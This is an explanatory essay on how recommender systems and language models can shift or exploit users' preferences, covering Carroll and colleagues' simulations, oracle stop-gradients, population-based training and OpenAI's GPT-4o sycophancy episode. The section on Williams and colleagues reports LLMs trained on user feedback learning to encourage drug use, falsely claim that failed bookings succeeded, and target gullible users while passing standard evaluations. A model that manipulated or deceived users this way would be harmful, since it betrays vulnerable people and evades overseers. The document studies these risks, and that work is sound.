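A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences whenever some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether designers could predict such shifts before deploying a recommender and train it to avoid them.

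One test of this used simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. An item is more engaging the closer its direction is to the user's. All users start near 130 degrees, but users near 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users drift toward preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they like now. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

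The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories under a mixture of recommenders and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network's only inputs were the items on offer and the choices users made, which a real platform would also have. It estimated each user's next preferences from these inputs, and an assumed formula for how people choose converted the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. To forecast the effect of an untried recommender, the researchers fed its recommendation to the model, sampled a choice, added both to the history and repeated the process.

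They listed *safe shifts*, changes they were fairly willing to trust, and treated large departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define a harmful shift. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender showed items at random, which they call the natural shift and use as a stand-in for having no recommender. A policy's distance from a safe shift is the engagement it gets minus the engagement the same choices would have produced under the safe preferences. In the narrow-content example, with the tastes at θ = 0 as the safe ones, this distance is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, the same as the steering part.

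The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores, which value users' choices by their current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the results of training and scoring with the simulation's true rules.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
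| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences far from where they had started. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30 per cent, which put the penalized recommender below even the short-sighted one. The rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Its choices suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it may have kept serving tastes that users had partly left behind.

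A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of users. The model's estimates ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but put the unpenalized one at 8.91 instead of 6.33. By natural preferences, they put it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The estimates for the penalized recommender were much closer, so the model was least reliable for the recommender that changed users most. It was still good enough for training, since a penalized recommender trained entirely on simulated choices reached a true sum of 15.52.

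Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating users increases the recommender's reward, so their experiment shows that a recommender can learn to manipulate users, but not how often real recommenders do.

The narrow-content example suggests that the weights in the sum must be chosen carefully. Suppose a random recommender would show narrow content half the time, which makes the natural share of narrow tastes 0.5. With equal weights, showing only narrow content scores 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.50, and showing only varied content scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.30 = 1.26, so the penalized site would still narrow its users' tastes. Without the natural baseline, narrow content would still score higher, at 1.00 to 0.96, and the site would switch to varied content only if the weight on initial tastes were above 1.14. The natural baseline also depends on the catalogue. If most of a site's videos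 are narrow, random recommendations will narrow people's tastes too.

### Whose preferences does the performative value count?

The better policy differs between the two columns of the narrow-content table, and the performative value resolves this by scoring each policy with its own column. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model that makes this choice explicit, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. In this model, a person has a changeable internal state u, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgments. Each u has its own reward function R_u(s, a), and an action can change both the outside state s and u. Any action can be scored using any set of preferences, including preferences the person no longer has or does not have yet.

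The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Under each outlook, Bob scores the actions as follows.

| Action | Bob's original preferences | Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
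| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

One natural objective is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. A system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step, while a system that does nothing gets 10 at every step. The first system's total is lower after two steps (0 against 20) but higher after three (100 against 30). Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ = 0.9, it gets 800 against 100. If every step were scored by Bob's original preferences, it would get −1,000 over the same horizon.

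The performative value gives Bob's original preferences even less weight, because it counts only the preferences that a policy has produced. Under the environment map, users respond at once, so the initial −100 disappears and always showing conspiracy theories is worth 1,000.

The problem remains if the designer includes u in the state. The designer must then write a single reward function for the enlarged state, and the obvious choice is to score each action by the preferences recorded in that state, which is the same as using real-time reward.

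A defender of real-time reward could accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob the conspiracy theorist really is that satisfied, and satisfying preferences is the usual justification for recommender systems. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges that justification in general. Carroll and colleagues object more narrowly that adding up the scores assumes Bob's earlier and later selves use the same scale. At γ = 0.9, the original Bob could block the influence by scoring the first exposure below −800, but the later Bob could then raise his own scores to make it worthwhile again. The model has no rule for where these adjustments should stop.

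### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Does the same, even when planning only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | Can lock people into their old preferences |
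| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences people would have had without the system | Never improves on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only policies that leave preferences on their natural path are allowed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Favors clickbait that costs trust later |
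| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward also has a less obvious weakness. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because it still serves his initial preferences. So a system can have a reason to change someone's preferences even when it gives the new ones no weight.

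The last objective also selects a policy that no other permitted policy improves on. It permits only inaction for Bob and would keep the site's current mix unchanged in the narrow-content example, even though it looks safest. In that example, any increase in narrow content would serve the population with x = 0.2 worse, and any decrease would serve the population with x = 0.8 worse.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives err toward either unwanted influence or excessive caution. They acknowledge that their evidence consists of a handful of very small constructed examples and their own judgments about which outcomes are acceptable. This evidence proves that each objective can fail, which rules out all of them as universal rules. It does not show that they fail equally often, and one of them could still work well in a particular application.

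### When steering is the purpose

In other settings, people make predictions in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) discusses the early warning systems that American states use to raise graduation rates. These systems have to predict reliably which pupils will drop out and also steer those pupils away from dropping out.

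Whether steering helps people depends on the loss. Consider the school from an earlier section, which helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out exceeds 1/2. The optimal prediction under squared error is 1/2, which leaves the pupil without help, at a loss of 0.25. A prediction of 0.51 would trigger the help and keep the pupil in school, but its squared error is slightly higher, at 0.26. Adding a penalty of more than about 0.01 for each dropout to the loss makes 0.51 the better prediction. The paper on outcome performativity notes that, in general, a loss can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts.

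People also welcome some changes in their own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that schools deliberately cultivate tolerance and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. A rule against all preference change would prohibit these efforts along with manipulation.

The mathematics alone cannot separate the two. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores them at +100 and −100. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only states, actions, rewards and transitions must make the system influence both people or neither. Many readers will want the system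 to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, although some will think the trainer should respect what Diana says now.

Carroll and colleagues concede that this argument depends on what the model leaves out. A fuller model could record how a person's preferences change, or what that person thinks of the change. They doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice, but suggest letting people score both actions and changes in their own preferences.

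### Changes that people endorse

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that this missing information is essential. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also care about how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from their own learning but resent the same change if someone else engineers it. Treating Diana and Bob differently would be justified if Diana wishes, even when tired, that she were keener on exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

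Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind the random-recommender baseline promising but its execution lacking. The baseline would penalize a site for teaching someone to enjoy mushroom recipes if random recommendations would not have done so, even if that person had hoped for the change.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that the signals recommenders use correlate poorly with users' meta-preferences, or what they want to want. A click on a video may mean that the user prefers it to the alternatives, or only that it was eye-catching. Limits that users set on themselves are more informative. The paper cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on themselves and kept using them through the final weeks without being offered an incentive. A platform that recorded such limits would have evidence that some of its users did not endorse their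 own habits.

Ashton and Franklin suggest another approach, in which a recommender warns users how an item is likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they recognize it. The warnings would require a good forecast of how an item will change people, which is harder to produce than a film rating.

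It also matters when the system asks. Kanwal and Tran want systems to keep changes in people's values "reflectively endorsed", among other conditions. Bob and the tired Diana would both refuse the influence beforehand and approve of it afterward. Asking about particular actions therefore gives the same answers in both cases, so the system would have to ask each of them what kind of person they want to be before it starts to influence them. Even this may not be enough. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then get genuine consent for everything that follows. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

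## Does ordinary training seek the stable policy or the optimal one?

An optimal policy may earn a higher return by steering its users, but this matters only if training tends to find such policies. Each round of retraining chooses the policy π′ that maximizes V(π′; π), its return in the environment produced by the deployed policy π. If π has made users easier to satisfy, every candidate benefits, so π gains no advantage from having caused the change. Retraining may still move users from one round to the next, but only as a side effect. Miller and colleagues give an extreme case in which the stable model is the same however strongly the data respond to the deployed model, while the optimal model depends on that strength.

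### Cutting the gradient

AI safety researchers have studied the same distinction for *oracles*, AI systems that only make predictions. Let p be the published probability of an event and f(p) its true probability once people have read the prediction. The expected squared error has the slope

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) f′(p).

The first term comes from changing the prediction while the event's probability stays fixed, and the second from the prediction's effect on that probability. In ordinary training, the system publishes p, observes an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and moves p down the slope of (p − y)², treating y as fixed. That slope is 2(p − y), which on average equals the first term and omits the second. Programmers call this kind of omission a *stop-gradient*. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a learner trained this way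 can settle only where p = f(p), so its prediction is accurate and performatively stable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* has an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Predictions of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate. Training with a stop-gradient leads to 10 per cent from any starting point below 60 and to 90 per cent from any starting point above it, so chance may decide whether the bank survives. A learner that minimized the full expected error would predict a run with certainty. That prediction would raise the true probability of a run to 94.6 per cent, still less than predicted, and its expected error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a prediction of 10 or 90 per cent.

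Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient because the predictions are honest and the system does not choose among accurate predictions to serve a goal of its own. They concede that the prediction it reaches may still be harmful.

The protection also depends on how the learner computes the slope. Many reinforcement learning methods try out different actions and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that training an oracle this way would push it toward the optimum, because each prediction affects the outcome that determines its score. But this method does not reward effects that build up over months and influence all trials equally.

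### Two channels of influence

A small example separates these two kinds of effect. Each evening on a video site is one episode, in which a viewer watches two videos. A varied first video earns a reward of 0.6 and a narrow one earns 0.4. After a narrow first video, the viewer is in the mood for another with probability c, and a second narrow video then earns 1. In all other cases, the best second video earns 0.6. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. Viewers used to variety have c = 0.4, but months of narrow first videos form a habit that raises c to 0.9.

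Suppose the site currently starts with varied videos, a policy π worth 1.14 per evening. The table shows what the site would gain by switching to π′, which starts with narrow videos.

| Source of the difference | Calculation | Contribution | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.200 | V(π′; π) − V(π; π) |
| Change of mood | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 | +0.144 | V(π′; π) − V(π; π) |
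| Change of habit | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 | +0.180 | V(π′; π′) − V(π′; π) |
| Total | | +0.124 | |

The mood changes within an episode, so its value is part of the ordinary return that retraining optimizes. The habit changes between deployments, as part of the shift in the environment that retraining does not account for. As a result, switching to the narrow policy has a predicted loss of 0.056, and retraining keeps the varied policy even though the narrow one is optimal.

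If viewers watched a third video in the same mood, the change of mood would be worth 0.274. Retraining would then switch to narrow videos even without counting the habit. So even a stable policy may influence users deliberately, in the sense that training rewards the influence. The previous section's split between learning and steering hides this, because it counts everything in V(π′; π) as learning, including changes to users during an episode.

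The boundary between the channels depends on how the designer sets up the problem. If an episode lasted a year and the state included users' habits, the change in those habits would become part of the ordinary return, and the stable policy would take account of it.

### Longer and shorter horizons

This may suggest that designers should keep the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues, who study changing reward functions, find three ways the horizon affects the incentive to influence people.

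- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that plans five steps ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten.
- It gives the system more time to recover the cost of influence. This is why narrow videos pay with three videos an evening but not with two.
- It can reveal costs that a short horizon hides, such as the trust that clickbait loses.

They also prove a theorem about real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences held at that step. The theorem covers a simple class of problems in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough, whether or not the person wanted to change.

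Engagement-based recommenders roughly maximize real-time reward. In the simulation from the previous section, Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender planned over a user's whole sequence of choices, so it could gain from changing the user's preferences within an episode. The short-sighted recommender also moved users toward the same preferences, though less, so removing the incentive to influence people can leave some of the influence in place.

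Recommender researchers are now building tools for longer horizons. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests a simulated user as a practice environment in which policies choose items over ten turns. The simulated user's reactions depend on its history, so a policy could in principle gain by shaping that history. Training in this setting could reward steering users or exploiting their weaknesses, although the setting is not itself an example of either.

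### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether a learner that should ignore its influence on the data does so. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in the data that the algorithm causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

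They designed simple "unit tests" for this. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its previous choice counts as the other player's move. The rewards are as follows.

| Choice now | Previous choice: defect | Previous choice: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now and 1 less at the next step. The researchers set γ = 0, so the agent should ignore the next step. It passes the test if it defects.

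Always defecting is the stable policy, since defecting is better in both columns. Always cooperating is performatively optimal, because it earns 0 in the environment it produces, while always defecting earns −1/2. The test therefore shows which of the two policies a training method finds. Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common tuning method that trains several learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had γ = 0 and the rewards were the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own training (the inner loop) compares the two choices within a column, while the selection among learners (the outer loop) compares whole learners, each in the environment it has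 produced, and so favors the optimal policy.

Cooperation appeared even when T = 1, where selection used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can mistakenly credit the current action with that benefit even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

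This suggests how ordinary retraining on logged data could go wrong. Suppose a log combines a long period of cooperation with a long period of defection and doesn't record the previous choice. Cooperation then averages 0 and defection −1/2, so a learner that uses the log will cooperate. A platform that pools data from several past policies could likewise credit a policy with the good behavior of users it had already shaped, unless the data record what those users had seen.

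Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests the site served poorly visited less. Population-based training ran 20 recommenders and, every ten steps, selected for those that predicted clicks most accurately. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ones trained without selection, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, they caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. This is steering, though in an environment that the researchers built to allow it.

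Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that each learner moves on before it can benefit from its own changes. In the unit test, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20 per cent in some runs with ten learners and T = 1. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by moving users between versions during a test, but this evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

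### Choosing versions by engagement

A company that tests several versions of a product and launches the one that keeps the most users is running an outer loop. In the video example, suppose it tests the varied and the narrow policy on separate groups of viewers. In a short test the narrow policy earns 0.056 less per evening, but once habits have formed it earns 0.124 more. If the company chooses by the long-run result, it will launch the narrow policy, even though no training run rewarded it for forming the habit. Waiting for users to adjust makes the measurement more accurate, and it also includes the gain from steering users.

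This kind of selection is a weak form of optimization. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, and the company can choose only among behaviors that its engineers have already produced, by accident or by design. But the effect can add up if each new version starts from the last version chosen.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. The company completed the rollout on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training had used an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

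OpenAI's process for choosing which version to release then failed to stop the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers created many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH felt wrong, but the company launched it. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts and that it went ahead because of positive signals from users.

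The episode shows an outer loop and the exploitation of an existing weakness, since many people already liked being flattered. It does not show steering, because neither account contains evidence that HH scored well by changing what users wanted. Users may have returned more often because they had formed a new habit, but they could equally have returned because they enjoyed the conversations.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, this change should discourage flattery that users come to resent. But it would also strengthen the incentive to influence users in ways that take longer to raise reward, including making them dependent on the product.

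### Training on feedback from users

Experiments can show what a model learns when users' ratings are the only reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used four settings:

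- people tempted by harmful behavior, such as drug use, who seek support from a therapy chatbot;
- customers whose booking fails without their seeing the error;
- people undecided about trying something harmful;
- people asking political questions.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

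In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", so that only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The user descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also distinguish the two groups by other cues when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

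The safeguards they tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

The therapy and political results show exploitation of weaknesses that the researchers set in the simulated users in advance. Training did not change the user population from one round to the next, so the environment map was constant. These experiments therefore cannot show whether training would lead to a stable policy or an optimal one.

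In the other two settings, the model steered users to some extent within an episode. It persuaded undecided users to take harmful actions, because those who took them had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Talking customers out of a booking also changes what they want. But the researchers acknowledge that the rewards for harmful actions were unrealistic, and no real people took part.

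Williams and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximize a reward have an incentive to influence its source by any means possible. This claim is too broad for ordinary training, which reinforces influence only when it increases reward within the same episode. Their episodes lasted one or two turns. When they tried episodes of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly.

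Later work disputes how much sycophancy comes from user or annotator feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human preferences (RLHF) can increase sycophancy. If people's judgments favor agreement even slightly too often, a model trained to maximize their approval can learn to put agreement ahead of accuracy. This is exploitation, because the bias is already present in the judgments.

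*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of training in models whose developers publish the whole process. It arose mainly in two stages before preference training, when the models learned to predict general text and then to imitate example answers. Sycophancy from these stages is not evidence of steering or exploitation, since no user was rating the model's answers. The ratings used for GPT-4o may still have caused sycophancy, because that model had a different training process. Results on the earliest stage conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce it.

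A model may also get worse when its users neither change nor reward bad behavior. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models that repeatedly learn from targets they generate themselves. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on comments from simulated users, who praise clear or useful answers and accept refusals without complaint. The model simulating these users is frozen, so any misalignment cannot come from changing them. Their instructions also contain no obvious weakness for the trained model to exploit.

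## How can a stable policy entrench the changes it caused in its users?

Retraining gives a policy no credit for changing its users, but it can still preserve the change because it fits each new policy to users whom earlier policies have shaped. If a policy accidentally changes users in a way that makes it the best policy for them, retraining can then keep it.

In the narrow-content example, a site shows narrow content with probability θ and varied content otherwise. The share of users with a narrow taste is x = 0.2 + 0.6θ. The average reward is x for narrow content and 0.6(1 − x) for varied content, so the two are equal when x = 0.375, which happens at θ of about 0.29. Retraining switches the site to only varied content if θ starts below this value, and to only narrow content if it starts above. Further retraining then leaves the policy unchanged.

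Suppose two sites start at θ = 0.28 and θ = 0.30. Their users are almost identical, with 36.8 per cent having a narrow taste on the first site and 38.0 per cent on the second. After each site retrains once and its users respond, the shares are 20 and 80 per cent.

Each site's data now support its own policy. Varied content yields a higher reward on the first site (0.48 against 0.20), and narrow content yields a higher reward on the second (0.80 against 0.12). These figures are correct, and a small test of the other kind of content would reproduce them. The policies are self-confirming, much like the inflation policy in Sargent's model. Neither site has any data on the tastes its users would have had under the other site's policy.

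Withdrawing the policy briefly does not undo the change. Suppose tastes move a fifth of the way toward their new level each round, and the second site switches to only varied content. Its earnings per recommendation drop from 0.80 to 0.12, then recover slowly, averaging 0.26 over the six rounds it takes for the share of narrow tastes to fall below 0.375. Until then, the site's data still favor narrow content, so it would switch back if it retrained.

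### What regularisation does to the two outcomes

Strong enough regularisation can make retraining converge to the same policy from any starting point, so one might expect it to prevent entrenchment. Suppose the site subtracts the quadratic penalty (λ/2)(θ² + (1 − θ)²), which favors an even mix of content, from its earnings per recommendation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the next policy:

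next θ = 1/2 + (0.96θ − 0.28)/(2λ),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is 0.36 + 0.48θ. A site that starts with only varied content moves to 0.36, 0.53 and 0.62, and approaches 0.69. A site that starts with only narrow content approaches 0.69 from above.

| λ | End point from θ = 0 | End point from θ = 1 | Users with a narrow taste at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 20% or 80% |
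| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 51% |

With regularisation at λ = 1, the outcome no longer depends on the starting point, but 62 per cent of users still have a narrow taste, about three times as many as under varied content.

A moderate penalty can cause a shift that would not have happened without it. At λ = 0.4, the penalty makes a site that shows only varied content start showing some narrow content. Users' tastes begin to change, and the feedback continues until the site shows only narrow content. This happens for every λ above 0.28 and up to 0.68. A very large penalty also changes users, because it makes the site show both kinds of content equally often, which gives half of them a narrow taste.

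### Earlier models of recommender feedback

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied such loops in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), before Mandal and colleagues introduced performative reinforcement learning. They modeled a user's interest in an item as a number that changes with every recommendation. In the self-reinforcing case, interest rises when the user clicks on the item and falls when the user ignores it, and higher interest makes a click more likely. They called a user's interests *degenerate* if those interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began. They proved that interest in any item the site keeps showing will degenerate if each change is bounded and if, on average, interest rises by at least some fixed amount when it is high enough and falls by at least some fixed amount when it is low enough.

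In one simulation, a site with 100 items showed a user five at a time for 5,000 steps. A site that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five changed those interests faster than two standard methods that also explore. Random recommendation changed them most slowly. Under every other method, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Adding a little noise to the exact ranking sped up the change because it helped the site find the items the user could come to like most, but larger amounts slowed it down. A steady supply of new items could stop the process if the site also explored.

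These results depend on interest reinforcing itself. Under the settings Jiang and colleagues used in their simulation, about half of the items work the opposite way. A click lowers interest in the item and ignoring it raises interest, so interest tends back toward neutral, as it would for a viewer who gets bored. This contradicts their statement that interest in every item moves to an extreme.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent users' tastes and items as directions. A user's taste moves toward an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes. If a site keeps recommending one item that the user likes even slightly, the user's taste converges to that item. Each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle between the taste and the item by 1 + a, where a measures how impressionable the user is.

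Suppose a = 0.1 and the item starts 60 degrees from the user's taste, so the match between them, measured by the cosine of the angle, is 0.5. After 20 recommendations the angle is 14 degrees and the match is 0.97. A site that measured only satisfaction would count this as a success. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total satisfaction lost stays bounded however long the site continues, so the site can keep recommending almost any item the user mildly likes. Users with different tastes can converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety *mode collapse*.

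They also show how a site could leave tastes roughly where they are. If one item lies 30 degrees to the left of the user's taste and another 30 degrees to the right, showing them equally often keeps the user in the middle, provided the user becomes less impressionable over time. The match is then 0.87 instead of nearly 1, so the site gives up about 13 per cent of the satisfaction it could have had by moving the user. The method fails if both items are more than 45 degrees away, because showing them equally often then makes small departures from the original taste grow.

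### When a generative model and its users change together

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from a catalogue that others supply, a generative model also produces the items. Its developer may train the next version on the outputs users liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this training also changes what users like.

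Their model has two steps per round. First, users choose among generated candidates, and the developer trains the next version on a mixture of the chosen outputs and *reference data*, which come from outside the loop. If users choose among many candidates, the share of category i in the model's output becomes

next pᵢ = (1 − g) × (reference share of i) + g × pᵢ exp(k rᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(k rⱼ).

Here g is the share of training data that the model generated, rᵢ measures how well category i matches users' current preferences, and k is how sharply users discriminate. Then users' preferences move a fraction of the way toward the new model's average output.

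With no reference data, g = 1 and small advantages compound. At k = 5, a category whose match is 0.1 better than another's grows relative to the other by a factor of 1.65 per round, or about 150 over ten rounds. Wei and colleagues prove that any single category can completely take over both the model's output and users' preferences. If every category has distinct features, each has its own stable end point of this kind. The system reaches a category's end point if that category starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences.

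With enough reference data, the process becomes a contraction and has only one end point. But the condition that guarantees this is so strict that, at k = 5, it allows at most about one generated example in ten billion. Solving the equations directly gives a far more useful limit. For ten distinct categories and an even reference mix, an even mix is the only end point as long as generated data make up less than about 43 per cent of the training set. At 50 per cent, an even mix can still persist, but a category with a large enough lead can keep about half of the output permanently.

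Wei and colleagues tested the model with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images and simulated users selected 5,000 of them. When the users initially wanted only airplanes and the developer used no reference data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent. When they initially wanted only cats, cats became dominant. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

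These runs do not show a model changing what people want. The simulated users moved only 1 per cent of the way toward the model's output each round, so at least 82 per cent of the weight on their original preference remained after 20 rounds. The airplane model matched a preference that its users had from the beginning. In the runs with reference data, the images ended up similar, but one group of users still wanted mainly airplanes and the other mainly cats, so preferences had not yet reached the single end point that the theorem describes. Using other rates of adaptation in additional runs mainly changed how fast preferences moved.

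The researchers also looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent or more of the output. They set the cost of an image at 25 to 30 for these four classes and at 1 for airplanes and cars.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
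| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Mix chosen by their algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The chosen mix met the target for a third less than the even mix that also met it. Their formula requires each protected class to make up at least 24 per cent of that mix, which leaves about 3 per cent for the other six classes combined. Reference data used this way are a deliberate counterweight, and the developer has to decide which categories deserve one.

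### The argument that retraining finds a stable signal

Hardt offers the best argument against expecting entrenchment. If part of the outcomes does not depend on the model, suitably regularised retraining finds the direction of that part, however strong the feedback is.

Let f(x) be the predicted watch time of video x. A higher prediction makes the site display the video more prominently, which raises its actual watch time. Suppose the average watch time is s(x) + b f(x), where s is the *stable signal*, such as the quality of the video, and b is the strength of the feedback. The site fits a new prediction a for each video by minimizing the expected value of

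(a − watch time)² + λa².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (average watch time)/(1 + λ), so each round of retraining produces

next f(x) = [s(x) + b f(x)] / (1 + λ).

The distance from the fixed point is multiplied by b/(1 + λ) each round. For positive b, retraining therefore converges whenever λ is above b − 1, and it ends at

f(x) = s(x) / (1 + λ − b).

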